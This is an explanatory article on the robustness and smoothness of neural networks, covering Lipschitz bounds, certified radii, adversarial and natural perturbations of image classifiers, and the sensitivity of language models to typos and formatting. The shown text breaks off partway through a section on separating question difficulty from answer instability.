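# Robustness and Smoothness of Neural Networks under Small Input Changes, and What They Mean for Trust

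## What smoothness and local robustness mean

A neural network is a mathematical function that a computer fits to a large set of examples. It takes an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, and returns an output, such as a label or a recommendation. A network is smooth if slight changes to its input change its output only a little. It is locally robust at a given input if slight changes to that input do not change its decision. Many networks that do well on ordinary test data fall short on both.

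*Feature-Guided Black-Box Safety Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes tests on a network that sorts dashboard-camera images by whether they show a red light, a green light or none. Recolouring a single pixel in a picture of a red light made the network label it green, with 90% confidence. Each image consisted of 37,632 numbers (112 by 112 pixels, with three colour values each), and changing about five of them, on average, was enough to alter the label. Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, call the red-light picture "arguably an artificial example", and they are right, because dirt on a lens would not change only the one pixel that matters. But ordinary mistakes can also change a label. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) shows a medical record whose label went from positive to negative after two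 misspellings. Such changes to an input are called perturbations, whether they are random, natural or chosen to do the most damage.

### From input to decision

A network receives an image as a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each colour in each pixel, and a text as a list of codes for its characters or word fragments. The list passes through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies what it receives by a table of weights, adds a constant to each result and applies a simple non-linear function. The commonest of these functions, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. The last layer of a classifier gives one number, the score, for each possible answer, and the answer with the highest score is the decision. The gap between the highest score and the next highest is the margin. (Many classifiers also convert their scores into percentages, which is where a "90% confidence" comes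 from, but the conversion leaves the order of the scores alone.)

Kwiatkowska and Zhang use a toy network small enough to work by hand. It has two inputs, two hidden layers with two units each, and two output scores. For the input (1, 0), the scores are 4 and −9, so the decision is the first answer, with a margin of 13. Changing the second input from 0 to 0.1 changes the scores to 3.8 and −8.3. The decision stays the same, though the scores move about seven times as far as the input.

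### What counts as a small change

A claim that a small change left a decision the same requires a measure of distance between inputs to define "small". For images, most work uses either the l2 or the l∞ distance. The l2 distance is ordinary straight-line distance, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each number. The l∞ distance is the largest change in any single number. Huang and colleagues list others, including l0, which is the count of numbers that changed.

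The choice of distance affects which changes count as small. In an image of the traffic-light size, with brightness running from 0 to 1, shifting all 37,632 numbers by 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file, makes no visible difference. The l∞ distance is about 0.004 and the l2 distance about 0.76. Changing a single number from 0 to 1 instead gives an l2 distance of 1, not much more than before, but the l∞ distance is also 1, which is 255 times as large. A limit of 0.01 in l∞ therefore allows only the first change, while a limit of ten changed numbers allows only the second.

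A guarantee for one distance can therefore look quite different when converted to another. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) compares its guarantees with earlier ones for the same small image network. Its median guarantee was 1.02 in l2, which converts to only 0.036 in l∞. The earlier method had guaranteed 0.1 in l∞ for more than 94% of examples.

Huang and colleagues write that the distance between two inputs should ideally reflect how similar the inputs look to a person. None of the usual distance measures does this well. For example, rain changes a large share of the pixels in a road scene, but it wouldn't make a human driver turn a different way. Huang and colleagues cite a driving network that steered left instead of right after researchers added rain to the image.

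Text has no pixel brightness to vary, so researchers usually measure changes to it by counting edits. The Levenshtein distance between two texts is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one into the other. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* that it meets the mathematical requirements for a distance, so definitions based on distance also work for text. However, it doesn't account for meaning. "Hypotension" (low blood pressure) and "hypertension" (high blood pressure) are two edits apart, while a faithful rewording of a sentence may be fifty edits from the original.

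### The Lipschitz constant

Once there is a distance, sensitivity becomes a ratio: how far the output moves, divided by how far the input moved. The ceiling on this ratio is the Lipschitz constant, after the nineteenth-century German mathematician Rudolf Lipschitz. Written out, it is the smallest number L for which

‖F(x) − F(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

holds for every pair of inputs x and x′. F stands for the list of scores, and the double bars for length in the chosen distance. If L is 3, moving the input by 0.1 moves the scores by at most 0.3. A function with a constant of 1 or less never magnifies a change at all, and mathematicians call it 1-Lipschitz.

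The constant is global if the inequality covers all inputs, and local if it covers only those in some region, such as the neighbourhood of one photograph. A function can have a modest local constant and no global one. For example, the slope of x² is 2x, so the function magnifies changes by a factor of at most 2 between 0 and 1, but its slope grows without limit as x increases. The attention layers in language models, which combine information from different parts of a text, behave similarly because they in effect multiply the input by itself. Luo and colleagues report that such layers have a finite constant within any bounded region but none over all inputs.

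The gradient of a function at a point lists its slopes in each input direction, and the gradient's length is the steepest slope there. For a function with a single output, on a region that contains the straight line between any two of its points, the Lipschitz constant equals the greatest gradient length in the region. The gradient at a single input is easy to compute, but it can be a poor substitute for the Lipschitz constant because the function may be far steeper a short distance away. Tsuzuku and colleagues warn that gradients of this kind give "a false sense of security".

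In discussions of robustness, a "smooth" function is one with a small Lipschitz constant. Mathematicians also use the word for functions that have derivatives everywhere, and therefore no corners. A function can be smooth in one sense without the other. A ReLU network has many corners but may still have a small Lipschitz constant. The function sin(1000x) has no corners, yet it can go from −1 to 1 when x changes by only about 0.003.

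### Multiplying the layers

Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*, note that no efficient algorithm computes the exact constant of an arbitrary network. An upper bound is easier to come by. If one layer magnifies a change at most 2 times and the next at most 3 times, the pair magnifies it at most 6 times, and so on through the network:

L(network) ≤ L(layer 1) × L(layer 2) × … × L(last layer)

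Each table of weights contributes a factor equal to its spectral norm, which is the most it can stretch any list of numbers. The added constants make no difference, and ReLU contributes a factor of 1. In Kwiatkowska and Zhang's toy network, the three tables stretch by at most 1.41, 3.62 and 2.41, and the product is 12.35. The network is small enough to find the true Lipschitz constant by checking every combination of units that ReLU sets to zero. It is 12.22, so the bound is nearly exact.

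In larger networks, the product of the layers' constants is usually larger than the network's true constant. The two are equal only if every layer receives its input from the direction in which it stretches most, and this seldom happens in all layers at once. Kuang and colleagues construct an extreme case with two steps. The first multiplies x by 1,000 and replaces a negative result with zero; the second multiplies by −1,000 and does the same. The bound is a million. But the first step's output is never negative, so the second step always outputs zero, and the true constant is 0. In earlier measurements that Kuang and colleagues cite, the bound was too large by factors ranging from 100 to more than 10^20.

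One problem is that the product of the layer constants depends on how the network's weights are scaled. If we divide a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by a million and multiply its outgoing weights by a million, the network computes the same function, but the product can grow about a million-fold. Undoing such imbalances can lower the product. For a small network that reads handwritten digits, Kuang and colleagues found a product of 26.78 before rescaling. Half a minute of rescaling reduced it to 21.94, and a more intensive method that ran for almost five minutes gave 17.88.

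For a big modern network, the bound on how much it magnifies input changes can become meaningless. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) reports on a language model with 145 million parameters. With the bound fixed at 10, the model predicted the next piece of text correctly 21.2% of the time. A version that matched an ordinary model's 39.4% had a bound of 10^264. That bound is too large to rule anything out, and it does not mean that the model actually magnifies changes by that much.

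### Why the decision jumps when the scores do not

A network's decision can change abruptly even when its scores change smoothly. Suppose a network takes a single number x as input, gives its two possible answers the scores x and −x, and chooses the answer with the higher score. Both scores are smooth because they are linear in x. Moving x from 0.001 to −0.001 changes each score by only 0.002, but it switches the decision from the first answer to the second.

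Every classifier that can give more than one answer changes its answer abruptly somewhere. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lipschitz Thinking* that this happens at the decision boundary, where two scores tie for the top. Because the answer jumps there, the function from input to answer has no Lipschitz constant. When engineers speak of a "Lipschitz classifier", they mean that its scores have a Lipschitz constant.

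No useful classifier is stable everywhere. Some inputs always lie so close to the decision boundary that nearby inputs get a different label, and some of these are real borderline cases, like a mole that two dermatologists would label differently. Robustness is defined locally because we can reasonably require only that the boundary not be too close to a particular input.

### Local robustness and how to count it

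A network is locally robust at an input x, for a distance ε, if it gives every input within ε of x the same decision as x. Any ε for which this holds is a robustness radius of x. The largest radius is the distance from x to the decision boundary, which Kwiatkowska and Zhang call the maximal safe radius.

Researchers cannot compute that distance exactly for most networks, so they find upper and lower bounds for it. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly on purpose so that the network gets it wrong, and finding one gives an upper bound. If there is one at distance 0.5, the largest radius is less than 0.5. Several methods can produce a certificate, which gives a lower bound by computing a distance within which the decision provably cannot change. Failing to find an adversarial example does not prove that none exists, since a better search may succeed. According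 to Brau and colleagues, many defences looked robust until someone improved the attack.

Researchers rate a whole network on a set of test inputs at a fixed ε. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the network classifies correctly both unperturbed and under the strongest perturbation that an attack has found within ε. Certified robust accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly and for which a certificate covers ε. Suppose a network labels 90 of 100 test images correctly, an attack succeeds on 30 of those 90, and certificates cover 45 of the remaining 60. Robust accuracy is then 60% and certified robust accuracy is 45%. The share of images that the network classifies correctly under every perturbation within ε lies between these two figures, because the other 15 images withstood this attack but have not been proved to withstand all others.

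Certified figures for text can be low even at the smallest possible distance, a single edit. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) bounds the Lipschitz constant of text classifiers with respect to the number of edits. On AG-News, a collection of news items sorted by topic, the method certified correct answers for 38.80% of items against any one edit and 13.93% against any two. The remaining items may be stable too, but the method could not prove it.

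### Worst case, average case and correctness

A single input within ε that changes the decision is enough to break local robustness. *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (2026) defines a less strict standard, probabilistic robustness, as the probability that a random perturbation leaves the decision unchanged. If one in a million of the points within ε of a photograph gets a different label, a random perturbation leaves the decision unchanged 99.9999% of the time, but the network is still not locally robust at that photograph.

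Which standard to use depends on who or what is changing the input. *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (2025) links worst-case robustness to security, where an attacker searches for an input that makes the network fail, and argues that probabilistic robustness is more practical for systems that face no attacker. Brau and colleagues likewise observe that adversarial perturbations rarely occur by chance unless they are large. However, the probability depends on which input changes it is averaged over. Fog, a different scanner and typing errors change inputs differently from random pixel noise, so a probability calculated from that noise may not hold for them.

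Neither standard requires the network's decision to be correct. If a network is confidently wrong at some input, Brau and colleagues write, a certificate guarantees only that it stays wrong throughout the neighbourhood. A network that ignores its input and always gives the same answer has a Lipschitz constant of zero and is robust at every distance. Kwiatkowska and Zhang, however, include the true label in their definition of local robustness, so a wrong decision can never count as robust. The definition above, which Brau and colleagues use and Huang and colleagues share in substance, does not refer to the true label, so only the accuracy figures measure correctness.

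Stability is not always desirable. A text classifier that was robust to any two character edits would have to give the same label to otherwise identical notes about hypotension and hypertension.

### A certificate from the margin

The margin measures how much the scores must move before the decision changes, and the Lipschitz constant limits how fast they can move as the input changes. Dividing the margin by the Lipschitz constant therefore gives a certified distance within which the input can change without changing the decision, up to a factor that must be worked out carefully.

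Tsuzuku and colleagues prove the result for l2 distance, and the argument is short. Let the network have constant L, and let the winning score at x lead the runner-up by a margin M. Add a perturbation of length d. By the definition of L, the list of scores moves by at most L·d. For the decision to change, some rival has to overtake the winner. Say that the winner's score falls by a and the rival's rises by b; then a + b must be at least M. But a and b draw on one budget. The whole list moves at most L·d in straight-line distance, so

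a² + b² ≤ (L·d)²

Under that limit, a + b is largest when a and b are equal, at L·d/√2 each, and their sum is then √2·L·d. As long as this is smaller than M, no rival can catch up, whatever direction the perturbation takes. Solving for d gives

certified radius = M / (L × √2)

If each score could move by the full L·d independently of the other, the divisor would be 2L. Luo and colleagues derive a general formula that gives this divisor for l∞ distance.

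With a margin of 2, the radius is 2/1.41, or 1.41, if L is 1, and 0.014 if L is 100. In an image whose pixel values range from 0 (black) to 1 (white), a radius of 1.41 covers changing any one value from 0 to 1, and almost covers changing any two. A radius of 0.014 covers changing one value by three steps out of 255.

The formula can understate how far an input can move before the prediction changes. In the toy network, the margin of 13 at the input (1, 0) and the layer bound of 12.35 give a radius of 0.74, but the two scores become equal only at a distance of 1. On real networks the shortfall can be much larger. For a small image network with ordinary training, Tsuzuku and colleagues certified a median radius of 0.012, while the perturbations that an attack needed had a median size of 0.97, about 80 times as large. They estimated that multiplying the layers' bounds together accounted for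 a factor of 40, and that all the other steps, including the one from margin to radius, accounted for a factor of about 2. In a network that they had trained for large certificates, the median shortfall was a factor of only 1.72.

A large margin alone does not prove that a network is robust. Multiplying the last layer's weights and constants by 50 also multiplies every score, the margin, and L by 50, so the radius given by the formula does not change.

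Brau and colleagues compare two networks on one photograph from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes. The first, ResNet-56, has 56 layers and was trained without any limit on its Lipschitz constant. Its top score led the runner-up by a margin of 10.2. In the direction in which the margin fell fastest at the photograph, that lead disappeared within a distance of about 0.07, an average loss of nearly 150 per unit of distance. Applying the formula to this network with L = 1 would give a radius of 7.2, about a hundred times too large. The second network was 1-Lipschitz by construction and guaranteed a radius of about 0.24, which implies a margin of only about 0.34. Its margin was about a thirtieth of ResNet-56's, but its guaranteed radius was more than three times the distance at which ResNet-56 lost its lead.

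This example is a single image. The 0.07 comes from moving along one direction, so a closer flip may exist in another. The 0.24 is a proved minimum, so the boundary of the 1-Lipschitz network may be farther away. Exact distances could therefore only widen the contrast. Still, 0.24 is small. Spread evenly over the 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 image, it changes each by about one step on the 0-to-255 scale.

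## How small changes alter the output of image classifiers

People who send spam or malware have long tried to evade detection software. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017), first presented in 2013, described a general way to do so. The attacker starts with an input that the classifier gets right and changes it in small steps, each in the direction that moves the classifier's output fastest towards the wrong answer, while staying within a set distance of the original. The method made a linear classifier label a handwritten 3 as a 7, although the altered image looked little like a 7. It also got malicious PDF files past detectors that counted the keywords in each file. The attack only added keywords, because removing them could have corrupted the files. Five to ten additions were almost always enough to evade a linear detector.

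The same year, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported the effect in deep image networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* and introduced the term "adversarial examples". They found an adversarial example for every image they tried, on every network. For AlexNet, a network that classifies photographs, the average change was about 0.0065 per pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than two of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. Some of the examples also caused errors in networks that had not been used to make them. Images of digits altered to cause errors in one small network raised another's error rate from 0% to 20.3%.

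Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, showed that a single well-chosen step can often change a classifier's answer. On handwritten digits, one step made a network misclassify 89.4% of the test images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its answers. The step changed each pixel's brightness by a quarter of the range from black to white, but people can still read such digits easily.

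### Searching with the gradient

Attacks of this kind use the same calculation as training. During training, a program measures the network's error with a number called the loss, which is high when the network gives the correct answer a low probability. The program computes how a slight increase in each weight would change the loss, then adjusts the weights to lower it. An attacker leaves the weights alone, computes how a slight increase in each pixel's value would change the loss, and adjusts the pixels to raise it.

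One forward and one backward pass through the network give the gradient of the loss, which contains a slope for each pixel value. Suppose the slope is 2 for one pixel and −0.5 for another. Brightening the first by 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.02, and darkening the second by 0.01 raises it by about 0.005. If the limit is an l∞ distance of ε, each pixel can change by up to ε regardless of the others, so the best attack adds ε where the slope is positive and subtracts ε where it is negative. Goodfellow and colleagues call this the fast gradient sign method. If the limit is an l2 distance, it applies to the changes in all pixels combined, and the attack changes each pixel in proportion to its slope.

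For a linear function, one such step gives the worst possible perturbation. A network's slopes change as the image changes, so a long step may overshoot or head the wrong way. The usual remedy is a repeated search called projected gradient descent:

1. Start at the original image, or at a random point within ε of it.
2. Compute the slope of the loss for every pixel.
3. Move every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss.
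4. If a pixel is now more than ε from its original value, or outside the range from black to white, move it back to the nearest allowed value.
5. Return to step 2, and stop after a fixed number of rounds.

### Why tiny changes add up

A linear example shows how changes too small to see can have a large effect. Take a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 pixel values, and a score that multiplies each value by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results. Now change every pixel value by 1/255. Each change moves the score by only 0.00004. If the attacker chooses every sign to match the sign of the weight, all the effects point the same way:

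150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 5.9

With random signs, about half of the effects are positive and half negative, and they nearly cancel. The typical size of a sum of n random signs is √n rather than n, so the score typically shifts by

√150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 0.015

The chosen perturbation therefore shifts the score about 388 times as much as the random one, a factor equal to the square root of the number of inputs. A perturbation with random signs would have to change each pixel by 388 steps to shift the score by 5.9, but the whole range from black to white is only 255 steps.

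The function in this example is not especially steep, with a Lipschitz constant of 3.9 in l2 distance. But the attack's 150,528 invisible changes together move the input an l2 distance of 1.5, all in the steepest direction. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that real networks are vulnerable because they behave much like linear functions, but theirs is one of several competing theories.

### Large random noise, small chosen changes

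Experiments on real networks also show that adversarial changes cause more errors than larger random ones. Szegedy and colleagues made adversarial examples for a small digit network with an average change of 0.065 per pixel, and the network misclassified all of them. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 caused no errors in the same network, and noise of 0.3 led to an error rate of 4.3%. Noise of 1.0 made the digits hardly readable, but the network still classified 51% of them correctly.

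Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, compared adversarial and random perturbations on the same images. They split the CIFAR-10 photographs into 45 two-way problems, such as aeroplanes against cats, and trained a network for each. By moving along the gradient, they could change the label of between 70% and nearly 100% of the correctly classified test images, depending on the problem. They then tried 2,000 random perturbations on each of these vulnerable images. At most 0.26% of the test images in any problem changed label even once in the 2,000 tries when the random perturbations were as long as the successful attack, and typically under 5% did when they were five times as long.

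The same paper uses a simple model to explain how both results can hold. Two classes of data are represented by two balls of radius 1 whose centres are 0.1 apart, with a flat decision boundary halfway between them. In two or three dimensions, the balls would overlap almost completely and the classifier would do little better than chance. But in very many dimensions, nearly all of a ball's volume lies close to the flat slice through its centre that is parallel to the boundary. Almost every point is therefore on the correct side of the boundary, but only about 0.05 from it. With 196,608 inputs, the size of a 256 by 256 colour image, moving a point 0.1 straight towards the boundary changes the label of practically every point. By the formula that Sutton and colleagues prove, moving a point 2.5 in a random direction has at most about a two in a billion chance of changing its label, because hardly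 any of that movement is towards the boundary.

Testing a network with random noise is therefore a poor way to look for adversarial examples, though it can still be useful for finding out how the network copes with such noise.

### Blur, weather and camera noise

Most changes to photographs in ordinary use are neither random pixel noise nor attacks. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduces two test sets for such changes, both built from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

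The first, ImageNet-C, contains 15 kinds of damage, including camera noise, motion blur, snow, fog and JPEG compression, each at five levels of severity. Hendrycks and Dietterich compared every network's errors with those of AlexNet, a network from 2012. ResNet-50, introduced in 2015, made 45% fewer errors than AlexNet on clean images but only 23% fewer on damaged ones. It made 43% fewer errors when the brightness changed, but only 11% fewer when the image looked as if seen through frosted glass. When they counted only the extra errors that damage caused, they found almost no improvement from AlexNet to ResNet-50.

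Many of these corruptions are easy to see. ImageNet-P, the other test set, is closer to the subject of small changes. It turns each photograph into a short sequence of more than 30 frames, in which the picture slides sideways one pixel at a time, say, or tilts or brightens slightly. The measure is the flip probability:

flip probability = (neighbouring frames with different answers) / (all pairs of neighbouring frames)

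If a network's answer changes three times in a sequence of 31 frames, the flip probability for that sequence is 3/30, or 10%. In sequences of random noise, the frames do not follow from each other, so each is compared with the clean first frame. Like local robustness, the flip probability does not measure whether the answers are correct. Hendrycks and Dietterich found "surprising instability" in the networks of the time. A training method described in *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification* (2019) later significantly improved results on both test sets.

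*Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs* (Levene and Harris, 2026) presents a newer measure that treats the network as a black box. It repeatedly adds random noise to the numerical inputs and finds the value that the network's average error stays below in 95% of trials. Repeating this with increasing noise gives a curve that shows how quickly performance declines. The measure takes little compute, but because it averages over a whole test set, it could miss a few decisions that flip easily.

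### When an attack fails

Biggio and colleagues found early on that a failed attack may only reflect a poor search. In their tests on PDF files, neural networks seemed much harder to fool than other classifiers. But the networks' output was almost flat far from the decision boundary, so the gradient was close to zero and the search stopped after a few steps. When they added a term that drew the search towards typical harmless files, it found changes that fooled the networks.

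Many later defences owed their good results to the same effect, usually without their designers realising it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on gradients that were useless to an attacker. The paper describes attacks that get around such defences and lists typical signs of the problem. Researchers began to treat the absence of five such signs as evidence that a defence was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, warn that a defence can show none of the five and still depend on obscured gradients.

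*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced a standard test called AutoAttack. It runs four searches and counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds. Two are versions of the repeated gradient search that set the step size automatically. They start with large steps, halve them when progress slows and resume from the best point so far. The third looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary. The fourth, Square Attack, makes random changes and keeps those that help. It needs only the network's scores, so obscured gradients do not stop it.

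One of the two gradient searches tries to raise the standard loss, which becomes extremely flat when a network is almost 100% confident, so the computer may round the slopes to zero. Dividing all the scores by 1,000 can restore the slopes without changing any decision. The other search avoids the problem by trying to raise a ratio of gaps between scores, which stays the same when all the scores are scaled. On one CIFAR-10 network, the search with the standard loss lowered accuracy only from 81.3% to 79.7%, while the complete test lowered it to 40.2%.

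Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 defended networks whose outputs did not depend on chance. For all but one, robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported, and for 13 it was lower by more than 10 percentage points. The designers of one CIFAR-10 network had reported a robust accuracy of 31.4%. The search with the standard loss left 89.5% of the images correctly classified, but the search with the score ratio made the network misclassify every image. The robust accuracy of a well-known network trained on adversarial examples fell only from 47.0% to 44.0%.

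AutoAttack can also miss small changes that would make a network misclassify an image, and Croce and Hein recommend it as a minimum test rather than "the ultimate adversarial attack". Only a proof can show how much an attack has missed. For one digit classifier in their study, AutoAttack left 93.96% of the images correctly classified, and a separate proof guaranteed at least 93.32%. A perfect attack could therefore have caused errors on at most another 0.64% of the images. Most networks have no such proof.

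### Larger models and more data

The networks in these early studies are small by current standards. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 more recent vision models, trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. They changed colours, overlaid geometric patterns, altered objects, and used corrupted images from ImageNet-C and a collection of artistic renderings. For each model, they measured the failure rate, which is the share of images the model classified correctly before the change but incorrectly after it. They estimated this rate where the unaltered images were not available. It was close to 50% for ResNet-50 and 10.3% for the best model, the largest version of DINOv2.

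Each tenfold increase in training data was associated with a failure rate 3.2 percentage points lower, but models trained on more data also tend to be larger. When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both factors together, the difference was only 0.5 points for a tenfold increase in data, compared with 12.5 points for a tenfold increase in model size. By that estimate, going from 1.2 million images to 22 billion would lower the failure rate by only about two points.

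I would not read this as showing that data hardly matters.

The 36 models also differ in design and training method, and a statistical fit cannot fully separate these influences. Among CLIP models (trained on images paired with text) of the same design, those with more training data almost always did better. Data quality also seems to matter, since DINOv2 learned from 142 million carefully selected images and two models trained on about 155 times as many only roughly matched it.

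People still did better than the models. Six volunteers sorted pictures from ten easy classes, with a geometric pattern hiding part of each picture, and averaged more than 93% correct at every level of difficulty. At the hardest level, even the best models in the comparison misclassified about 13% of the images that people recognised.

Zimmerli and colleagues call all six kinds of change attacks, but none of them uses a model's gradients, and many are plainly visible. The results are therefore better evidence of how well large models handle unusual pictures than of how well they handle tiny worst-case perturbations. A model could do well on all six and still fail under a gradient search. Zimmerli and colleagues leave it to future work to test whether the same trends hold for gradient-based attacks.

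### If nobody is attacking

Researchers disagree about how much worst-case results matter when an image classifier has no attacker, as may be the case when it sorts holiday photographs or checks for fog at an airport.

The survey *A.I. Robustness* (Tocchetti, Corti et al., 2022) notes that natural perturbations are more likely than adversarial ones in the real world. *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations* (Scher and Trügler, 2022) goes further and argues that the distance to the nearest adversarial example is not a valid measure of stability under chance changes. An image may have an adversarial example very close by, but in a direction that no ordinary accident would take. Another image may have none that close, which makes it safer from an attacker, but be more likely to be misclassified by accident because it has many slightly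 farther away, in directions that measurement errors often take.

Scher and Trügler propose measuring probabilistic robustness for each prediction, using a model of the errors that could occur in the application. An insurer, for example, could check whether a rejected applicant would still have been rejected if the details on the form had been slightly different, and pass the unstable cases to a person. The method draws many random samples, so it suits inputs made up of a few numbers rather than whole photographs.

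Goodfellow and colleagues argue that adversarial examples reveal a weakness in what image classifiers have learned. They compare these classifiers to a "Potemkin village", an impressive front with little behind it, because they do well on natural data without having learned the concepts that determine the right answer. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that one defence against adversarial examples also made predictions considerably steadier under everyday changes, even though attackers had already found a way past it. This suggests a practical link between resistance to adversarial examples and stability under everyday changes, but the evidence comes from only one defence.

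Worst-case robustness guarantees stability under natural changes that stay within the tested distance, but many natural changes exceed it. Shifting an image by one pixel can turn a black pixel white at a sharp edge, which is far beyond the l∞ limit of 8/255 common in CIFAR-10 tests. Testing with random noise cannot replace testing with blur or fog, because blur and fog change neighbouring pixels together, and the effects may not cancel out. For users who do not face attackers, the most direct evidence of stability is how often the classifier's answer flips under the changes their images will actually undergo.

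## How wording, spelling and format alter the answers of language models

Text has no equivalent of a 1/255 change in a pixel's brightness. Even a one-character edit can noticeably change what a language model receives. A program called a tokenizer first splits the text into tokens (common words, word fragments and punctuation marks) and replaces each with a number. A familiar word such as "problem" is often a single token, while the misspelling "porblem" is split into fragments. *perturber* (Tran, 2026) describes a tool that makes 68 kinds of edit. Doubling some of the spaces in one question lengthened it from seven tokens to nine, while writing "off" for "of" in another left the count at 20.

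The gradient searches that work on images cannot be applied directly to text, because consecutive code numbers usually stand for unrelated words. Most researchers instead collect edits that ordinary users might make, apply them to questions with known answers, and count how many results change. An edit is a meaning-preserving change if the right answer stays the same. Prompt sensitivity is how much a model's answers vary under such changes to its prompt, the text it receives.

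### Checking that the meaning stays the same

Researchers who edit a question to test a model have to check that the answer stays the same. In *Brittlebench*, a set of tests from Meta, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) accept an edit if it leaves the expected answer unchanged and keeps all the information needed to find it. They checked the four riskiest kinds of edit: typos, dropped small words such as "of", merged words and split words. GPT-5 judged 2,400 edited questions and flagged five as failing this standard. Three experts labelled a smaller sample and agreed with GPT-5's verdicts 94% of the time. The failures came from edits to critical words and symbols. For example, splitting "greater than" can change the logic of a question.

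Tran's check was stricter because it tested whether two texts had the same meaning rather than the same answer. A language model acting as judge accepted all the layout edits but only 74% of the word-level ones. However, the check used only six source texts.

An edit can be large even when it leaves the correct answer unchanged. By default, Brittlebench puts typos in about half the words of a question. Its stray-space edit has a one-in-ten chance of inserting up to ten spaces after each character. People can usually read the result, but most users type more carefully than that, so these tests measure robustness to badly damaged text more than to occasional mistakes.

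### Early results on formatting

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, changed only the format of prompts. A prompt might label its parts "Passage:" and "Answer:" and separate them with two vertical bars. Their program, FormatSpread, varies the capitals in the labels, the punctuation after them, the spacing and the numbering of options, while keeping the words the same. It uses half of a fixed budget to search for the format with the highest accuracy and the other half to search for the one with the lowest. The spread is the difference between these two accuracies.

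Across 53 tasks, each tested with ten formats, the median gap between the best and worst format was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest, for LLaMA-2-13B, was 76. For GPT-3.5, tested with 320 formats, the median gap was 6.4 points and the largest was 56. The two medians are not directly comparable, because trying more formats can widen the gap but not narrow it.

The format also affected which model scored higher. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led the other by at least two points in one format, there was a 14% chance that the trailing model led by at least two points in a different format. All these models date from 2022 or 2023.

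### What Brittlebench found

Romanou and colleagues tested newer models and more kinds of change. They used six sets of multiple-choice questions on subjects including science, mathematics and logic, and sorted the changes into four groups:

- Word-level changes are typos, dropped small words, stray spaces, and split or merged words.
- Padding adds five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end of the prompt.
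- Added context gives the model a persona, an emotional plea or an explanatory rewording.
- Paraphrases are rewordings by GPT-4o that change the vocabulary, the sentence structure or both.

The table gives each model's accuracy on the unchanged questions and the percentage points it lost under the most harmful change in each group.

| Model | Unchanged | Word-level | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
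|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 74.0% | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 81.5% | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4% | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5% | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

These are the worst results in each group, so typical losses are smaller. Claude Opus 4.5 (released in 2025) lost its 6.5 points to stray spaces, but it lost 4.3 to typos and only 0.2 to spaces around punctuation. GPT-5, also from 2025, lost its 9.3 points to typos. That 9.3-point average depends heavily on the choice of question sets. When Romanou and colleagues resampled the six sets, its 95% interval ran from 4.1 to 17.2 points.

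The paper's headline figure, a fall in average performance of up to about 21%, matches the result for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. Its accuracy dropped from 43.5% to 21.9% with quotation marks around the prompt.

A single change altered the ranking of the six open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) in 63% of cases. This counts any swap, even between two models with nearly equal scores. Swapping two neighbours in a list of six lowers the rank correlation from 1 to 0.94. The average correlation was 0.91 for changes to the spaces around punctuation, so the order hardly changed, but 0.63 for added line breaks.

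Outside the multiple-choice tests, word-level changes to a set of programming tasks reduced Qwen3 32B's success rate from 37.2% to 0.9%. The model often copied the altered words into its code, for instance writing a variable as "numbe r", so a program with sound logic would not run.

### Separating hard questions from unstable answers

A model's results can vary because some questions are harder than others or because the same question gets a right answer in one wording and a wrong one in another. Brittlebench separates the two by scoring each right answer as 1 and each wrong answer as 0, then splitting the variance of the scores:

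total variance = variance between the questions' average scores + average variance within a question

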